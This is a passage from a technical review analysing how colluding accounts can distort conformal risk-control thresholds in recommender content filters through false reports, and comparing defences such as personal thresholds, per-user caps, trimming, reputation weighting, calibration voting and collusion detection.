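De Toni and colleagues propose starting new users with a default risk tolerance and refining it as feedback arrives. They did not test this, and the default could be either a looser risk limit or a fixed threshold. With a looser limit, the platform can guarantee a risk of at most 5% after 19 records and at most 1% after 99. Since the average reporter objects to only 0.2% of videos, an unfiltered feed would usually meet both limits. With a fixed threshold, new users get a usable feed but no guarantee. The fixed threshold is safe from false reports only if the platform doesn't calculate it from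 current reports. Giving new users the old shared threshold would leave them open to attack.

The system could also mix the two kinds of video at random. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that use a modified list only some of the time, with a probability that keeps the expected loss within a limit. Its formula allows a probability of α(n + 1) after n records without a loss. Under this formula, a user with 80 records and no reports could get new videos in about 12% of places and safe repeats in the rest. This would keep the guarantee but cause more repetition than the worst simulated attack did. The paper's improved method takes advantage of fractional losses, so it would not help with single reports, which are either 0 or 1.

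### Borrowing from other users

De Toni and colleagues also suggest giving new users the risk tolerance of people they are connected to, or of people who behave similarly. This supplies the missing records, but some may come from colluders.

Suppose the platform pools the records of 50 similar users, each with 80 records, for a total of 4,000. At a limit of 0.15%, the pool can contain at most five surviving reports. One colluder among the 50 can reach that maximum with five false reports on low-risk videos, about 6% of the colluder's own records. The attack harms only users who borrow from this pool, but the colluder can choose the pool by watching what its members watch. Unlike an attack on the shared threshold, which affects everyone equally, an attack on a pool can single out, say, new users interested in one political movement.

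A platform that borrowed data only from accounts a new user had chosen to follow would be harder to attack than one that also borrowed from the user's followers, because a colluder can follow a stranger but cannot easily make the stranger follow back. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues proposed a similar scheme, in which users with little feedback could opt into signals shared by friends or a community they trust.

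*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives one way to borrow data from other groups and still keep a statistical guarantee. The method combines a few observations from a new group, such as a school, with data from many other groups. In a recommender, each user would be a group. The guarantee requires the groups to be exchangeable and their sizes to be unrelated to how their members behave. Colluders break the exchangeability requirement, because an ordinary new user is not exchangeable with a pool that contains them. The size requirement is doubtful even without an attack, since people who watch more may also report differently.

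The effect of false reports also depends on whether other users' data is used for prediction or for calibration. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) describes using other people's data to improve the prediction for a known person, while the guarantee still comes from that person's own observations. False reports could then make the predictions worse but could not distort the calibration. This approach would still require the 666 records. *Passable for Whom?* (2026), a study of whether people find a pavement passable, instead personalises predictions from a few answers and calibrates the threshold across people. A recommender built that way would need little data from each user, but a group could still push up the shared threshold.

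### Thresholds for clusters of users

A platform could also set one threshold for each cluster of similar users. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) is the closest model, though it grouped kinds of image rather than people. With a single threshold on ImageNet, a large image dataset, the system's sets of possible labels included the right one 89.8% of the time, close to the 90% goal. But this rate was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs. A separate threshold for every class would fix this in principle, but many classes had too little data.

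Ding and colleagues used one part of the calibration data to group classes with similar score distributions and the other to set a threshold for each group. They put classes with too few examples into a leftover group and set its threshold using all the data. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes the same fallback.

Clustering users by how much they report, and giving each cluster its own threshold, would separate frequent reporters from people who hardly ever report. This should remove much of the unfairness of a single threshold. It would also limit the harm from some attacks, because colluders who reported 10% of their videos would be clustered with honest heavy reporters and would harm only them. Colluders could get around this by behaving normally while the platform formed the clusters and starting to report afterwards. New users would go into a leftover group, whose threshold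 depends on everyone's reports.

Clusters also make it easier to attack a particular community. Among 400,000 calibration users, 40 colluders are only 0.01%. If the platform divides those users into 100 clusters of 4,000 and the colluders all get into the same one, they make up 1% of it, the share that caused the largest losses in the simulations. Larger clusters would make this harder but would fit each member less well, so a platform would have to consider both attacks and accuracy when choosing cluster sizes.

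### The risk model remains shared

Personal thresholds do not protect the risk scores, which false reports could still distort if the platform retrained its risk model on everyone's reports.

Suppose false reports lead a retrained model to raise the score of every chess video from 0.3 to 0.6. A user with a long history and no reports has a threshold of 0, which filters nothing, and still sees chess videos. Another user has honestly reported several wrestling videos scored 0.55 and needs a threshold of 0.5 to remove them. That user also stops seeing chess videos, despite never having reported one. Recalibrating on the user's own records would not restore them, because any threshold strict enough to remove the wrestling videos also removes every video with a higher score, including the chess videos.

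## Defence: limiting and detecting groups of reporters

Personal thresholds stop colluders from affecting other people's filters, but setting each threshold requires hundreds of records from that user. A platform without those records has to keep pooling reports and limit what a group can do with them. It could cap each user's influence, give more weight to users whose past reports proved accurate, use a calibration method that tolerates some bad data, or detect the group and ignore its reports. De Toni and colleagues tested none of these defences. The evidence for them comes from other problems, such as image recognition and fake review detection, so their effect on false reports is mostly inferred.

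### Capping what each user counts for

The platform in the earlier example has 4,000 calibration users, 40 of them colluders, lists of 20 videos and a risk limit of 0.15%. Before averaging the users' risks, it could replace each risk R with min(R, c), where c is a cap. With a cap of 5%, a user who reports all 20 videos in a list counts for 5%, the same as a user who reports only one.

Conformal risk control still works with capped risks, because it needs only a known maximum. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives the rule for any loss between two bounds: the platform adds the upper bound to the sum of risks, where the ordinary rule adds 1. With a cap, the rule becomes

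λ̂ = inf { λ : (Σ min(R_j(λ), c) + c) / (Q+1) ≤ α },

where R_j(λ) is the risk of calibration user j. The 40 colluders can now use up at most 40 × 0.05/4,001, or 0.05 percentage points of the limit, however many videos they report. In numbers of reports, the cap has this effect when each colluder reports two videos:

| | No cap | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Total that the limit allows | 120 | 120 |
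| Reserved for the next user | 20 | 1 |
| Used by the 40 colluders | 80 | 40 |
| Left for the 3,960 ordinary users | 20 | 79 |
| Cut needed in ordinary users' reports | 87% | 50% |

Much of the gain comes from the smaller reserve, which helps even when nobody is attacking. For example, 4,000 honest users would send about 160 reports without a filter. To achieve its promised 25% reduction, the platform has to cut these reports by 26% instead of 37.5%.

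The cap works best against a few accounts that report everything. It raises the number of such accounts needed to use up the whole limit on a platform from 5 to 119. The cap does not affect a colluder who reports only one video per list. Lowering it further would not help, since that would shrink an honest user's single report by the same proportion as a colluder's.

The cap weakens the guarantee, which now covers only capped risk. Average capped risk could be 0.15% even if 3% of users disliked every video in their lists. True average risk could then be 3%, twenty times the limit. That case is extreme, but the cap does ignore some honest dislike. If a user objects to four videos in a list, removing three of them does not reduce that user's capped risk.

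On Kuaishou, few lists would be affected. If a user reports 2% of videos, ten times the average, and the reports fall at random, about 6% of that user's 20-video lists would contain two or more reported videos. Real dislikes are probably more clustered than random reports, and the users who most want a filter are the ones who lose out.

### Trimming the heaviest reporters

A harsher version drops the users who report the most from the calibration set. Dropping the top 40 would remove most of a group whose members each report two videos. But the platform would also drop 40 users when there is no attack. They would account for at least 40 of the 160 honest reports, so the average would fall by about the promised quarter even if the platform filtered no videos.

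*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same problem in detecting abnormal data points. Abnormal points hidden in the reference data make the test too cautious, much as false reports make the filter too strict. Deleting the most extreme points overcorrects, because some of them are normal. The paper proposes labelling a limited number of points so that the abnormal ones can be removed more reliably.

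A recommender's only source of labels for negative feedback is the user who gave it. To check a report, the platform could show the user the video again and see whether they report it again. Honest Kuaishou users did so about 70% of the time, but a colluder could do so every time and appear more sincere.

The mathematics of trimming explains when it can work. Let ε be the share of bad records, and suppose a rule keeps a fraction p_c of the clean records and p_d of the bad ones. According to *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, the share of bad records after trimming is

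ε·p_d / ((1 − ε)·p_c + ε·p_d).

If 1% of records are bad and the rule keeps 99% of the clean ones but only 10% of the bad ones, the bad share falls to 0.1%. If it keeps both at the same rate, the share stays at 1%.

The rule should also leave the clean data largely unchanged. Trimming by reporting rate cannot do this, because the reporting rate is what the platform is trying to measure. The analysis also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the trimming rule, but colluders who knew the rule would report just under the cut-off.

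Some systems trim the highest and lowest values as a precaution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that this can be counterproductive in a document-search system that combines scores from many participants. If the attackers all send values below the honest range, trimming the top removes an equal number of the highest honest values. Accounts that never report would have the same effect on a recommender.

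*Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (2024) tested capping and trimming as defences against fake accounts, but those accounts interfered with the recommender's training rather than with a filter's threshold.

### Influence that reporters have to earn

A cap treats old and new accounts alike. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami instead proposed the influence limiter, under which a new rater can barely move the system's predictions and gains influence only when their ratings help predict what other people like. Fake accounts therefore have to contribute useful ratings before they can do much harm. The drawback is that honest newcomers also have little influence, and Resnick and Sami later proved that any system that resists manipulation must discard some honest information. In 2018, Tschiatschek and colleagues applied a related idea to people who flag fake news, using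 Bayesian statistics to estimate how reliable each flagger is.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a recent successor, proposes a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together. Every new identity starts with the minimum weight, w_min, and earns more through contributions that pass review. Someone who controls m fake identities therefore gains influence at most in proportion to m · w_min. If a new account had a twentieth of the normal weight, 40 new accounts would count as much as two normal ones. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that enough fake identities can still outweigh established members, and that a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker.

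All of these methods need some way to find out who was right. For violation reports, moderators can judge this. With a record of their decisions, a platform could tell a prolific but accurate reporter, like the Instagram user in Etienne and Çelebi's study, from an abusive one.

For negative feedback, the nearest substitute is whether other people report the same video, which would favour the attackers. A typical video with 1,000 viewers gets about two honest reports, so most honest reporters would have almost nobody agreeing with them. If 40 colluders report the same video, each has 39 others supporting the report. This measure would therefore reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes and increase that of the group.

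Weighting calibration users by reputation would also change the guarantee. The platform would then limit a weighted average of their risks, which reflects new users' risks least, because they have the lowest weights.

Robust voting limits how far any one user can move the result, without judging individual users. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos to say which ones should be recommended, combines their judgements this way. A common tool is the median, which a small group can hardly shift however extreme its votes are. But most users in the Kuaishou sample reported nothing, so the median user's risk would be zero at every threshold, and a platform that calibrated on the median would never filter anything.

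Selvam and colleagues explain that Community Notes scores notes for quality. Its safeguard, which requires support from people who usually disagree, suits that purpose. But a recommender has to predict what each person wants, and some people will still want a chess video even if others from opposite camps agree that chess is dull.

### Calibration methods built for bad data

Most research on attacks against conformal prediction addresses a different problem, that the guarantee could fail. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) assume that the calibration data are clean and that an attacker alters the new input, for example by changing an image slightly. Their method keeps the guarantee by returning a longer list of possible labels. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian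 and Xing (2025) distort the calibration data to prepare for such inputs, and stronger distortion also gives longer lists. For risk control, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes replacing each measured risk with the worst risk among similar inputs.

These methods all buy safety with caution. Against false reports, that would make matters worse, because the filter is already too strict.

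Researchers have also begun to study attacks that make predictions less useful. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes an attack in which participants send inflated scores to make the system's predictions too vague to be useful. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) analyses how precise predictions remain when both the training and the calibration data contain bad records.

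Voting is the method that comes closest to what a recommender needs. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) split the calibration data into separate parts and calibrate on each one. A label enters the final list only if enough of the resulting prediction sets include it. One bad record can affect only one part, so an attacker has to corrupt many parts to change the outcome.

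The main experiment used 1,000 images divided into 22 parts, with a target of including the right label 90% of the time. Under the method's formula, a label needed the support of 18 parts to be included. With four bad records, over 93% of the lists were provably safe from losing a label. With 15, over 87% were provably safe from gaining one. The protection against additions is stronger because an attacker has to influence many parts to add a label but only a few to remove one. Longer lists are equivalent to a stricter filter, so the method gives its strongest protection where a recommender needs it.

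The obstacle is that each part must meet the minimum number of records by itself, which is nine at a limit of 10% but 666 at 0.15%. At 0.15%, the invented platform could make only six parts from its 4,000 users, and 40 colluders spread at random would almost certainly end up in all six. A bigger platform would have more parts, but if colluders remained 1% of users, they would still outnumber the parts by more than six to one.

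A cap of 5% would reduce the minimum to 33 users per part, which would allow 121 parts. But in parts that small, even one surviving report would be too many, so most of them would need a strict filter even if every user were honest. The proof also covers lists of labels, not average risk, so a recommender would need a new proof.

A platform that knew the size of the group could loosen the limit to compensate. If colluders are 1% of users and report 10% of their lists, raising α from 0.15% to about 0.25% would restore the original promise to everyone else. But if the group did not exist, honest users would fit within the looser limit with no filter, so the platform needs to know whether it is under attack before it adjusts the limit.

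### Looking for accounts that keep turning up

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) looks first for unusual ratings and then at the accounts involved, whereas many detectors start by looking for accounts that behave alike. The method measures how much an item's latest ratings differ from its usual spread of ratings, then subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. Each account's score is the sum of these results over all the items and periods in which it was active, so an account that is repeatedly active where ratings are unusual gets a high score.

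Guo and colleagues tested this on real Amazon reviews. In a block of 30 ratings, they changed six to five stars and assigned those six to invented accounts. They report the results as ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen invented account scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison account. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ratings changed per planted account | ROC-AUC |
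|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

The accounts in this comparison also differed in activity. When each planted account was paired with a clean account that had exactly the same activity, the figure for eight ratings was 0.744. When there were two kinds of group to find, adding a measure of how often accounts appeared together raised the result to 0.874, from 0.750 for the better of the two methods alone.

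These rates are useful for deciding whom to investigate but too low for automatic punishment. An investigator would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones hidden among about 1.68 million real accounts. Inspecting the most active accounts first would have taken only 907 inspections, because the planted accounts had eight reviews each, which happened to be unusually many.

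Some attacks made the attackers look less suspicious than honest accounts. When the researchers changed only three ratings per block, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.182, because the extra five-star ratings brought the block closer to its usual pattern. In a separate simulation, the method separated the group from honest accounts almost perfectly when the group was active a fifth of the time. When the group was active all the time, the method did no better than chance, because honest accounts were present for just as much of the distortion.

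### Why false reports would be harder to spot

Nobody has tried this detector on negative feedback. It should do well against a group that wants to bury one video, since a video with 1,000 viewers normally gets two honest reports, and 40 false ones would stand out.

But a group that wants to raise the shared threshold does not need a common target. Each colluder can report different videos that look safe in their own feed, and each of those videos then gets three reports when it might otherwise have had two. The platform might notice that total reports had risen by half, from about 158 to 238, but it could not identify anyone from that total because every active user contributes to it.

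Colluders who report rarely are harder still to catch. Someone with 80 calibration records who reports 1% of them sends a single report, and the Amazon test found no usable evidence in accounts with only one changed rating. Guo and colleagues do not intend their method to handle one-off attacks or disposable accounts.

Attackers can also hire real people, whose accounts are harder to detect than bots. De Toni and colleagues cite research that found prices of $0.80 to $3 for 100 real users to interact with a chosen profile. At those prices, 40 colluders would cost about a dollar. The 3 million accounts needed to reach 1% of Kuaishou's daily users would cost $24,000 to $90,000, if any seller could supply them.

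A detector does not have to be very accurate to be worth using if the platform responds mildly. Suppose it catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. On the invented platform, it would flag 36 colluders and about 40 honest people. Suspending all of them would be indefensible, but the platform could leave their reports out of the shared calibration. The four remaining colluders would use up eight reports, down from 80. The honest people would keep their accounts and lose only their influence on the threshold, although that loss would be larger if the detector tended to flag people who report a lot.

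### A simulator with its own defences

Li, Shao and Lyu (*CoSimRec*, 2026) built a simulator to measure how far coordinated accounts can get chosen items into other people's recommendations. In the main experiments, 200 simulated users received lists of ten from 1,000 items over 30 rounds, and everyone's behaviour in one round affected the next. The researchers compared each attack with an otherwise identical run without one. On LastFM music data, an attack on a recommender that favours popular items gave the group's items an extra 47% of the places in other people's lists. The attack had practically no effect when recommendations were random.

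The simulator also shows that an attack's effect depends heavily on its target. In a test with nine films, fake profiles had essentially no effect on a retrained LightGCN recommender until they equalled about 20% of the number of users, and they had a reliable effect only at 25%. De Toni and colleagues used a risk model from the same family as LightGCN and needed just 1% of users to do serious damage through the threshold.

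Li and colleagues compared several defences, all of which lower or rearrange items' ranking scores:

| Defence | Effect on the group's exposure |
|---|---|
| Penalise items whose activity is synchronised | Fell in all six settings |
| Penalise popular items | Varied widely |
| Make lists more diverse | Rose slightly on average |
| Penalise items with similar content | Rose slightly on average |
| Penalise items with low credibility | Fell by more than 98% in several settings |

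The credibility penalty did so well because it used information from the simulator about which items belonged to the attack, which no real platform would have. The synchronisation penalty is more realistic, but Li and colleagues assumed that it detected synchronised activity without error.

The simulated accounts promoted items, and the synchronisation penalty would probably be less effective against false reports. A burst of likes works by making an item look popular at that moment. But the shared threshold depends on all the calibration records, so colluders can spread their reports over a month without reducing their effect. De Toni and colleagues assume that group members share a target and an action but do not need to act at the same time.

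Synchronised behaviour is also often innocent. Li and colleagues mention fans, civic movements and people responding to emergencies, and recommend gradual measures or a closer look before suppression. Detection based on synchrony would flag a sincere campaign against a video as well as a false one.

### Choosing between the defences

These defences fail against different groups, which is a reason to combine them.

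| Defence | Group it stops | Group it misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one report per list | A few accounts that report almost everything | Many accounts that report one video each | Someone who dislikes several videos in a list counts as if they disliked one |
| Earned influence | New accounts opened for the attack | Patient accounts, and members who confirm one another's reports | Newcomers and people with unusual tastes count for less |
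| Vote between separate calibrations | A group too small to reach most of the parts | A group of 1% when the limit is 0.15% | Small parts make the filter stricter for everyone |
| Detection | Accounts that repeatedly attack the same targets | Accounts that report rarely or choose different videos | Sincere campaigns and some heavy reporters lose their say |

The cap is the strongest candidate for the first defence to adopt, because it needs no judgement about who is honest, appears to do little harm on Kuaishou, and makes the filter less strict even without an attack. It would also be easy to test, since it changes only how the platform adds up risks. A cap forces attackers to use more accounts, and giving newer accounts less weight, regardless of whether others agree with them, would make those extra accounts less useful. The two measures together would still not stop about 120 established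 accounts, 3% of the calibration set, that each report one video the risk model scores as safe. A platform that expects such a group would need personal thresholds, at least for users with enough history.
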